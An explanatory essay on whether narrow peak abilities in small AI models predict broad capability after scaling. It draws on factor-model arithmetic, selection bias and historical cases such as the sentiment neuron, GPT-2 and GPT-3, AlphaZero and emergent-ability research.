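# Whether narrow peak abilities in smaller AI models predict broad capability after scaling

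## Peaks, averages and what it means to predict

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly guessing the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text. Whenever a guess is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its guesses. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, estimates that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, after exponential growth since 2012.

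Scaling means training a model with more parameters, data or compute, and usually more of all three. Developers track the results with the loss, which measures how badly the model guesses the next word, and with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates the loss, or a benchmark score, to the resources used in training. The loss falls smoothly as models grow, but individual skills develop less regularly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes some skills that small models lack and larger ones have, though researchers dispute how abrupt such changes are.

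Small models cost less to train than large ones, so developers train them first and use them to try to predict what a large model will do. The obvious measure to use is the small model's average score. But small models are uneven, and one that fails most of its tests may do surprisingly well on a single task. Many people would see a peak like that in a child as a sign of great promise. The question here is whether a peak in a small model predicts a larger model's broad capability, and whether it does so better than the average score.

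### What counts as a peak

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a very narrow peak. Bhatia took the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order, and wrote out a million solutions as sentences in a tiny artificial language. A small language model trained on those sentences solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards, including boards that were not in its training data. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, the model made a few moves and then lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. Randomly scrambled boards are almost never that close to the solution, so the training data contained almost no examples like it.

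Here, a model has a peak when it does far better on some tasks than on others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this unevenness by expressing each score as a number of standard deviations above or below a human average. In its worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 above on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 above on the contest and 0.47 above on the puzzles. The average of the two scores rose from 0.49 to 1.38, mostly because the puzzle score improved. With only two tasks, the example can only illustrate the method. The peak also had little room to grow, because the contest has just 15 questions and the older model already answered 13.2 of them correctly on average.

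A model's strongest ability may also be every other model's strongest. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares several AI systems on eight abilities and finds profiles of much the same shape at different overall levels, with language and factual memory near the top and planning near the bottom. A high language score is therefore a peak within the model's own profile, but it doesn't set the model apart from its peers. A model can stand out from its peers even on a task where its raw score is poor, provided that similar models do worse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a faint pattern of this sort. Alongside one large general dimension, it finds a small second one that separates models that are good at multi-step work with tools, but weak at vision and mathematics, from the rest.

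People also speak of a peak when a model succeeds once in many attempts at one problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so a best-of-many result means little unless the number of attempts is known.

A model or person has a peak ability in a task or domain where they do far better than their own average or than their peers. The alternative predictor is the average score, which is either the mean of many test results or a weighted composite of them.

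### What there is to predict

The outcome, the later result that someone wants to forecast, varies just as much. A developer with a small model that adds well may want to know whether its larger successor will also add well. This forecast covers only the same skill, and it can come true even if the successor's writing or planning is mediocre.

A developer may instead have several training recipes (combinations of data and settings) but be able to afford only one large run. The developer trains a small model with each recipe and hopes that the small models rank in the same order as large ones would. Decision accuracy is the share of recipe pairs for which the order is the same at both sizes. A test can give inaccurate predictions of every large model's score and still be excellent for this purpose, as long as the error is the same for every recipe.

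The question about peaks concerns the most ambitious outcome to predict, which is broad capability, or a larger model's standing across many tasks. This outcome needs its own measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives each model a single number and finds that it predicts benchmark scores well, though it concedes that a model can lead in coding and trail in interpreting images. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that every such number measures something related to capability, not capability itself. If the outcome is an average of benchmarks, and the small model's average comes from the same benchmarks, both reflect the quirks of those tests, which gives the average an advantage over the peak as a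 predictor.

Morris and colleagues expect a model's general level of ability to predict where spikes may appear later, rather than the reverse.

### Ten tests and one general ability

A small calculation shows what to expect before any evidence comes in. Suppose many small models each take ten tests. Let g stand for a model's general ability, and let u stand for whatever helps or hurts it on one test alone, such as a knack, special practice or luck. Each model has one g and ten separate u's, all independent of each other and all varying between models with a standard deviation of 1. The score on any one test is

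x = √ρ·g + √(1−ρ)·u

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from general ability. Statisticians call this a latent factor model, because nobody observes g directly. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts, researchers have borrowed the approach from the study of human intelligence and fitted such models to the benchmark scores of language models.

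When ρ is 0.5, general ability and the test-specific part count equally. Correlation measures how closely each predictor tracks g, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

For a single test that someone picked in advance, the correlation is √0.5, or about 0.71.

The mean of all ten scores predicts general ability much better. General ability enters every score in the same way, so averaging doesn't change it. The ten u's partly cancel, which cuts their contribution to the variance from 0.5 to 0.05. The mean's correlation with general ability is therefore √0.5/√0.55, or about 0.95.

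The highest of the ten scores has a correlation with g that falls in between. That score equals √ρ·g plus √(1−ρ) times the largest of the ten u's. The largest u varies less from model to model than a single u does, because at least one of ten draws is nearly always fairly high. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the largest u a standard deviation of about 0.59. The test-specific variance is therefore 0.5 × 0.59², or 0.17, and the correlation is √0.5/√0.67, about 0.86.

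Ranking models by one test picked in advance puts about 75% of pairs in the right order of general ability, compared with about 83% for their highest score and about 90% for their mean score. The highest score is therefore good evidence of general ability. It beats a single test because finding it means looking at all ten results, but it reflects less of the information in them than the mean does.

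This order holds for every ρ strictly between 0 and 1, though the gaps shrink as ρ rises. Real values may well be higher than 0.5. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance over ten benchmarks and 156 models, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% among leading models. With ρ at 0.75, the correlations become 0.87 for the fixed test, 0.95 for the highest and 0.98 for the mean. But g varies less among small models of similar size than across a collection that runs from weak to strong, so the effective ρ among small models is probably lower.

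### How a peak can win

The calculation assumed that all ten tests work. Small models often score at the floor of a test, the range near zero or chance where scores don't distinguish weak models from one another. Suppose nine of the ten tests are at the floor and their scores are pure noise, with a spread as large as that of the tenth. The tenth test still correlates with g at 0.71, but the mean of all ten correlates at only 0.71/√10, or about 0.22. Ranking models by the mean puts about 57% of pairs in the right order, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

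To use this result, a forecaster has to know which test tracks g. If all ten sets of scores are centred on the same value, the highest of the ten is usually noise, and its correlation with g is about 0.12, lower than the mean's. The peak predicts g better than the mean does when the forecaster named the test beforehand, or when scores on it are so far above the floor that the test is unmistakable.

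The mean's correlation with g depends heavily on the size of the noise. It recovers to 0.39 if the noise has half the spread of the live test, 0.50 if it has a third, and 0.68 if it has a tenth. For example, on multiple-choice tests with 100 questions and four options per question, pure guessing gives scores around 25% with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. If scores on the live test have a standard deviation of 15 points, the mean of the raw percentages correlates with g at about 0.53. With 1,000 questions per test, the correlation is 0.68. Rescaling all tests to the same spread, a common step in building a composite, lowers the correlation because it gives the floor noise as much spread as the live test.

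When there is no noise, the mean reaches 0.71 and ties with the live test, because it is then just one tenth of the live test's score plus a constant. The mean never does better than the live test. The live test's advantage under noise comes more from the nine dead tests than from any special promise in the peak, and a forecaster could drop those nine without losing anything.

A single test can also forecast better than the mean if it measures a skill that spreads, meaning that a model with an unusual amount of it now will improve at many other things when scaled. So far u has had no effect on later capability. If one test's skill spreads, later broad capability is g plus some multiple of that test's u. With a multiple of 0.2, the mean of ten tests still forecasts better, at 0.95 against 0.83. The two are equal at a multiple of about 0.4, and at 0.5 the single test leads, 0.95 to 0.90. The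 forecaster must again know which skill it is. If all ten specific skills spread equally, the mean would include the benefit of every one and would still forecast better.

People still disagree about whether narrow skill in AI models spreads to other abilities. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the OpenAI co-founder, the podcaster Patel asked why a model with superhuman results in coding contests should not also become a programmer with better taste. Sutskever answered by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought current models resemble the first, because their developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then create more.

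The analogy fits the ten-test model well. The first student's result is mostly u, from practice that doesn't transfer to other tasks, and the second's is mostly g. Their scores could be identical despite the difference in hours of practice, so a peak is much easier to interpret when we know how much training went into it. Bhatia's puzzle solver is the extreme case, since it trained on a million solved examples and has no other skill. But Sutskever offered an intuition about people and did not measure models, and his analogy allows for peaks that appear without special training.

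### Why the highest score flatters

Even a well-chosen peak tends to look better than it is. Every test score contains some luck, from the particular questions or from the randomness in a model's answers, and the highest of several scores tends to be one that had good luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where the option with the best estimate tends to fall short of it, even when each estimate is unbiased on its own.

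If ten models would each get exactly half the questions right in the long run, luck will still move each score on a 100-question test by about 5 points either way. On average, the highest of the ten will score near 58, and the same model will fall back to 50 on a fresh set of questions. The same happens when one model takes ten such tests in different subjects and is equally good at all of them. Its best subject will appear to be about 8 points above its true level, although the model has no real peak.

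When the models really do differ, some of the winner's lead is genuine. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overstatement as

√(V·(1−λ))·m

Here V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality, and m is the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per candidate, about 1.54 for ten candidates. If true ability in the example also had a standard deviation of 5 points, λ would be 0.5 and the winner's score would be about 5.4 points too high.

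Selection can even make a loss look like a gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a change that makes a model worse, tested with noise as large as the loss, where the developer keeps the change only if the measured effect is positive. When such a change is kept, the measurement is too favourable by about 1.53 times the loss on average, so a change that lowers the score by one point appears to raise it by about half a point.

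This inflation doesn't distort a ranking if every model takes the same number of equally noisy tests, because it is then the same on average for all of them, but it does distort comparisons when some developers search more than others. The expected maximum rises from 1.54 to about 2.5 standard deviations as the number of draws goes from ten to a hundred, so a developer who tried a hundred variants can expect a higher peak than one who tried ten. Averaging is the usual way to reduce noise, but Arbuzov points out that it removes only independent errors, not those that the measurements share. If the same formatting trick raises scores on all ten tests, it also raises the mean.

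### A larger model is rarely the small one grown up

An eight-year-old who plays brilliant chess will have the same brain at forty, with memories and habits carried forward. Developers usually train a large language model from random parameters rather than continuing from a smaller model, so the two models share only a training recipe.

Whether a small model learns a skill depends partly on chance. Baherwani and colleagues studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting point. Some of the smaller models learned the simple task of continuing a sequence that had already appeared in the text, while others of the same size never did. At 160 million parameters and above, all ten models of each size learned it. Whether a particular small model had the skill therefore didn't help predict what larger models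 trained the same way would learn. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests that such splits occur because skills compete for a small model's limited capacity, and the random starting point and the order of the data influence which ones it learns.

The u in the ten-test model has two sources. Part of it comes from the training recipe, such as a large share of computer code in the data, and can recur in a larger model. The rest is specific to one training run and does not recur. The balance between the two matters even for predicting the same skill in a larger model. Suppose g carries over completely and ρ is 0.5. If all of u carries over as well, the small model's score on a test correlates perfectly with the larger model's score on that test, while the small model's mean over the ten tests correlates with it at only 0.74. If half of u's variance carries over, the correlations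 are 0.75 for the single test and 0.71 for the mean. If none does, the mean is the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.67 against 0.50 for the single test.

Large models are usually trained from scratch, but some are grown from smaller ones. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Meituan started a large model by copying and stacking the layers of a trained model half its size. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) calls this kind of growth increasingly common. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) reports limited adoption in large-scale training. It finds that doubling a model's size speeds up training most reliably, and that beyond some growth factor, training from scratch is more efficient. A doubling is small compared with the increases in scale for which people most want forecasts.

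Small models can also be derived from large ones. In distillation, developers use a large model to train a smaller one. In pruning, which *Small LLMs* (2026) compares with training from scratch, they cut a large model down and continue training what remains. A small model made in either way may have inherited its peak from the large one, so finding the same strength in both does not show that the small model's peak predicted the large model's ability.

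Comparisons with children therefore need care. A child's early success can affect later development by attracting teachers and further practice, whereas a small model's peak ability affects its successor only if the developers act on it. Patel suggested childhood, or evolution, as the human counterpart of a model's initial training on text. Sutskever saw some resemblance to each but thought neither really fits. He said a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data and knows far less, but knows it more deeply and does not make the mistakes models make.

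## Early language models and game-playing programs

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a small language model on Amazon product reviews and found that it had become very good at telling praise from complaint. OpenAI, where all three worked, built GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 could do many kinds of tasks. Game-playing programs had much stronger peak abilities. They beat the best human players at chess but never learned to do anything outside games.

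### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained their network on 82 million reviews to predict the next byte of text, which in English is usually the next character. Training took a month on four graphics chips. As the network processed a review, it kept a running summary in 4,096 numbers, one for each of its units. No labels in the training data indicated which reviews were favourable.

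The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to those numbers. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a benchmark of sentences from film reviews, it correctly labelled 91.8% as positive or negative. The previous record, 90.2%, came from a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier matched the old record with only 232 labelled examples, while earlier systems had used 6,920. Nearly all of the useful information was in one unit. On another set of film reviews, that unit alone gave 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. Picking the best of 4,096 units inflates its measured accuracy a little, but a unit unrelated to sentiment would be right only about half the time.

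On other tasks, the network was ordinary or poor, and Radford and colleagues called its performance "noticeably lopsided". It was no better than earlier methods of the same kind at separating subjective sentences from objective ones. Its estimates of how closely two sentences were related in meaning correlated at 0.79 with the reference scores, compared with 0.86 for an older model trained on books. On a large set of Yelp reviews, mostly of businesses, it did slightly worse than a simple classifier based on short word sequences.

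OpenAI said the team was very surprised, and suggested that such discoveries were "a general property of certain large neural networks" that learn by predicting what comes next. It proposed trying broader text, larger models and even video, and admitted that the phenomenon was "more mysterious than clear". It did not predict that a bigger version of this particular network would be good at everything.

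### GPT-2

The work that followed changed almost every part of the method. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) replaced the 2017 network with a transformer, the design that most large language models still use. GPT-2, the largest of their four models, had 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on the text of about 8 million web pages linked from Reddit posts that had received at least a few upvotes.

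GPT-2's main result was a peak in text prediction, the task it was trained to do. It set records on seven of eight text-prediction benchmarks without any training on those benchmarks. One of them, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when that word can be guessed only from the context. GPT-2 got 63.2% right, and the previous best was 59.2%.

GPT-2 was much weaker at skills it had not been trained for. To get a summary of a news article, the researchers added "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that often introduces a summary, after the text and kept the first three sentences GPT-2 wrote. These scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article and 31.6 for the article's first three. GPT-2 often muddled details, such as how many cars had crashed. It did respond to the request, though,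 since its score fell to 15.0 without "TL;DR:".

GPT-2 could translate from French even though the researchers had tried to remove foreign-language pages from its training data. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 500 times less than earlier systems had used to learn translation without paired translations. GPT-2 still beat several of those systems, although the best of them scored almost three times as high. It also answered 4.1% of a set of trivia questions correctly, while the smallest of the four GPT-2 models answered no more than 1%.

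Radford and colleagues inferred that large models trained on varied text "begin to learn how to perform a surprising amount of tasks" without explicit teaching, though they also wrote that GPT-2's performance on such tasks was far from usable in practice. They were encouraged that many different skills had appeared and tended to improve as the models grew. Most of the individual scores were unimpressive, so this is closer to an argument from average performance than from peak performance.

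### GPT-3 as a forecast that came true

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) judged GPT-2's results on untrained tasks to be far inferior to those of specialised systems, so they based their forecast for larger models on the trend in loss rather than on GPT-2's best scores. Loss had fallen smoothly as earlier models grew, and it tracked performance on many tasks. They thought it plausible that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters, would improve in the same way. The paper credits two of its authors, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, with first predicting that a giant language model would show continued gains.

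To test the idea, the team trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The training mix was 60% filtered web pages, 22% pages like those used for GPT-2, and the rest books and Wikipedia. The loss stayed close to the predicted curve as compute grew another hundredfold. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, but some skills, including arithmetic, improved sharply only at the largest size.

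Four tests used in both papers show how individual strengths and weaknesses carried over. Higher scores are better on all four, and the best earlier results are those Brown and colleagues cite for comparison.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 without examples | GPT-3 with examples | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 63.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
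| French to English translation | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Natural Questions (trivia) | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% | 44.5% |

GPT-2 did best relative to its rivals on LAMBADA, and GPT-3 also had its largest lead there, so that peak recurred. In translation, GPT-2 was far behind its rivals and GPT-3 was slightly ahead, although the researchers doubted that 35.0 was the true record. GPT-2's prompts for translation and trivia already contained examples, so the fair comparison on those tasks is with the column for GPT-3 with examples. Part of the gain in translation probably came from the data, because 7% of GPT-3's training text was not in English.

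Conversely, earlier results on LAMBADA had led some researchers to underestimate what a much larger model would do, even on that benchmark. One record-holder was twice the size of the previous one but scored only 1.5 points higher, and they concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the record by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them.

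GPT-3 became known for performing new tasks from few or no examples, an ability that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes was mostly absent in its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 also had odd gaps. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rewording the question several ways didn't help.

Brown and colleagues wrote that very large language models "may be an important ingredient" in general language systems, but warned that pure text prediction might run into limits. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, records that several participants expected the trends to continue well beyond GPT-3's size. The trends did continue, and developers later added other kinds of training to models of this type, which now write software and prove new theorems.

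### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs like it search through enormous numbers of possible continuations and score the resulting positions using features designed by human experts, such as king safety. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) observe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that applying such a program to another problem would take a great deal of further work.

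DeepMind's AlphaZero had no handcrafted chess knowledge beyond the rules. It started with random play and learned from games against itself. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search used those estimates to choose better moves. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the final results. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. The fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

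The same algorithm also mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one approach could be both general and strong. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The chess network's only outputs were chess moves and estimates of the result, so it could not play Go or summarise an article. More training or a larger network would have made it better only at chess.

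Neither program therefore provides much evidence about whether a narrow peak ability predicts broad capability. A chess engine has only one ability, so there is no separate average score to compare with its peak as a predictor, and no larger version of it could have become broadly capable. AlphaZero's training method, reinforcement learning, did carry over to language models. In this method, a system learns from rewards such as winning a game. Brown and colleagues suggested in 2020 that it might help language models overcome the limits of text prediction, and developers have since used it heavily.

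### A language model that could play chess

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that continues whatever text it receives, and users soon noticed that it could play chess. Slatton (2023) estimated its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, at about 1800, the level of a good club player. The model beat the chess engine Stockfish at a setting rated 1700 and lost to it at one rated 2000.

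In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave a language model the written record of a game so far, and the model predicted the next move as it would predict the next word of a story. It made no illegal moves in a few thousand, and it coped with positions that were very unlikely to appear in any training text. It also copied human habits. After an opening that people play as a joke, it gave the joke reply, which is a terrible move. The model solved only half as many positions when Carlini presented the same ones with bizarre but legal histories.

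The chess skill of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had little to do with its other abilities. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quotes OpenAI's description of the model as having "similar capabilities as GPT-3 era models". GPT-4 was already available and much more capable in general, yet Slatton could not get it to play properly, and it made illegal moves against Carlini. A year later, the blogger Dynomight tested a range of language models against Stockfish. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the one surprise.

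Some of the gap came from how people tested the models. Dynomight later concluded, in Willison's summary, that turning the task into a chat conversation badly hurts play, and careful prompting brought the newer GPT-4o close to the old model. That can't be the full explanation, because other companies' models show a much smaller gap between their chat and plain versions, as Rauno points out in *Rauno's Shortform*. Even so, a peak that disappears when the question's format changes is hard to use as a predictor.

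Language models' chess ability has not improved as fast as their general ability either. *ChessBench* (July 2026), a short note, still describes leading models as novices that lose track of the board, though these models were far ahead of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at most other tasks. Giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. The note is a weak source because an AI model wrote it.

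### Did it matter that nobody trained for the peak?

One explanation for the different outcomes is that the game programs were designed or trained for the skills at which they peaked, while the OpenAI models developed theirs as by-products of learning something broader. In the ten-test model, practice on one task raises only u, so a skill that appears without deliberate practice might be better evidence of g, general ability.

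AlphaZero fits this explanation, but the sentiment neuron fits it less well than its name suggests. The training objective was broad, but Radford and colleagues chose product reviews because they wanted a good representation of sentiment. One of the network's best results was on a set of Amazon reviews that almost certainly overlapped with its training data. It was surprising that a single unit captured sentiment so cleanly without labels, but less surprising that a model trained on 82 million reviews learned about praise and complaint.

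GPT-2 was a purer test because its developers avoided assumptions about which tasks it would face. It was best at text prediction, its training objective, and poor at tasks it was not explicitly trained for, such as translation and summarization. Any evidence these secondary abilities gave forecasters came from how many there were and how they improved with model size.

The chess-playing language model is the hardest case to classify. Its objective was as broad as GPT-2's, and OpenAI sold it as a tool for writing text, so its chess looks like a by-product. But OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games selected for players rated above 1800, and the older model may have had similar data. Such data can't be enough to produce strong play, given how badly GPT-4 played in chat, but it would mean that the peak was at least partly trained. The model's rating can't show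 whether its skill was a by-product, because Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a language model on chess and reached 1788, almost exactly the rating that Slatton reported for a model supposedly built for prose.

The explanation has a problem whether the chess ability was a by-product or was trained. If it was a by-product, it appeared in a model of modest general ability, and later models with broader ability lacked it. If it was trained, then a model with a broad objective can still have a peak that isn't a by-product, and outsiders can't tell which kind it is without seeing the training data. The distinction between by-products and training also leaves out accidental practice. The internet contains a huge number of chess games, so a model that learns to predict internet text may get intensive practice at chess even if no one at the company has thought about chess.

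A simpler explanation is that the language models had broader training. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from text on nearly every subject and could attempt any task that someone could put into words, whereas each of AlphaZero's networks learned one game and could play only that game. A forecaster who knew this would have expected the language models to become broader, whatever their best scores were.

### What people remember

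These stories are weak evidence for any explanation, because people chose them after learning how they ended. The sentiment neuron is famous partly because GPT-3 followed. Other by-products of training appeared in much the same way, but few people treat them as early signs of broad capability. Radford and colleagues mention a 2015 network with units that tracked line length and quotation marks, and a 2018 model that learned to translate names while training to write Wikipedia articles. The 2017 paper describes the sentiment unit as a scaled-up example of the same phenomenon as the 2015 units. Nobody has counted how many such by-products appeared in models that did not lead to broadly capable ones.

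The missing count can greatly change how well an early peak appears to predict broad capability. In a hypothetical set of 100 lines of research, ten eventually produce a broadly capable model. Nine of those ten had a surprising by-product peak early on, but so did 54 of the other 90. Of the 63 lines with such a peak, nine succeeded, or 14%, compared with 10% of all lines. The peak would be a very weak sign of later success, but someone who had heard only about the nine successes would think it never failed.

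The OpenAI sequence is also a single, loosely connected line of research. GPT-2 had a different design and different data from the 2017 network, so it was not a scaled-up version of that network. The two models shared some developers and the idea that a model learns other things by predicting text. The sentiment neuron may well have encouraged those developers to continue, in which case it influenced the outcome without measuring anything about the later models. Comparing peak and average ability as predictors would require many small models that differ in both, and a larger successor to each. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had smaller versions, but within each family, average ability and most individual skills rose together with size.

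## Arithmetic and other skills that appear suddenly with scale

Most versions of GPT-3 could barely add. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that it first had real success with three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters. Only the largest version, with 175 billion, could handle sums with four or five digits. A forecaster who looked only at the smaller models' results on these longer sums would have seen scores close to zero.

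Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against training compute, the curve stays flat near the bottom and then rises sharply.

Wei and colleagues collected published results rather than training new models. Many of the results came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced set of more than 200 tests. Its arithmetic test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's accuracy stayed near zero while compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a family of Google models, jumped at 68 billion. The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the skill, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it. It also depends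 on the method. Training models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions helped models with as few as 40 million parameters.

Average scores can be just as uninformative. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, averages multiple-choice results over 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. In the three model families that Wei and colleagues compared, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion scored much better.

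### One wrong digit spoils the sum

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, independently of the other digits. It gets a whole answer of L digits right with probability

p^L

If a model has a 50% chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others, it gets a five-digit answer right about 3% of the time. At 90%, it does so about 59% of the time. Accuracy on single digits may therefore improve steadily while scores on a test that credits only perfect answers stay near zero and then rise sharply.

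| Chance that each digit is right | One-digit answers right | Five-digit answers right | Ten-digit answers right | Average wrong digits out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.2% | 0.001% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 17% | 3% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |

Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with p at 0.3 gets about one in 400 five-digit answers right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero nearly four times out of five.

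Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, counting how many tokens (the pieces of text a model writes, here roughly digits) someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer. Scored this way, the models improved smoothly with size. When they also wrote more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers. The formula treats digits as independent, which they acknowledged is not true of real sums, but it reproduced the general shape of the results.

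They then looked at other claims of emergence on BIG-Bench. More than 92% involved either exact match or full credit for the right option in a multiple-choice question. Both are standard ways to score such tests, which partly explains the high share. The team found stronger evidence by producing jumps deliberately. They trained small image networks that improved smoothly, and a sudden "ability" appeared when they counted an answer as right only if the network classified several images in a row correctly.

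The same calculation affects which abilities look like peaks. A model with a per-digit accuracy p of 0.9 on every kind of problem scores 90% on a test with one-digit answers and 35% on a test with ten-digit answers. It appears to be much better at the first test, although its per-digit accuracy is the same on both. Exact scoring also shrinks the differences between weak models and widens those between strong ones. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 2 points to the score on five-digit answers, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 18.

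### What the scoring argument leaves open

A smooth rise in p doesn't make it easy to forecast how often whole answers will be right, which is what matters to someone who needs correct sums. If a forecaster expects p to reach 0.85 and it reaches 0.9, the five-digit score will be 59% instead of the predicted 44%. The forecaster also needs a reason to think that p will keep rising. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the models' loss on the right answers improved while their scores were still flat, but they couldn't tell from this at what model size the scores would start to rise.

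*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under one measure but rises smoothly under a finer one. For a forecaster, the label matters less than whether the finer measure was available beforehand. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the examples published by then might well be products of the analysis, though they did not deny that language models could have emergent abilities.

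The formula also doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests, where each answer is a single choice and no errors compound. Wei and colleagues raised this point in 2022, and some of the clearest jumps they reported were on such tests.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) partly explains why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A model gives each option a probability, and the usual scoring method counts the most probable option as its answer. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.4. The model is marked correct if the other three get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.5. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale.

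The team measured how closely scores on individual questions tracked training compute in five model families. In their example, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Only about 40% did when the score was the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

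In the 2023 paper, some of LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probabilities a model assigns. But the 2024 paper found that the Brier score does not restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong options. Performance can therefore be hard to predict for larger models even when the curve for existing models is smooth.

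According to Schaeffer and colleagues, adding more questions doesn't solve the problem, because shifts among the wrong options don't cancel out as ordinary noise does. However, they cite Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends in results pooled over dozens of benchmarks than in single tasks. This supports the average as a predictor, and forecasts from composite scores build on it.

### Easy questions get harder for a while

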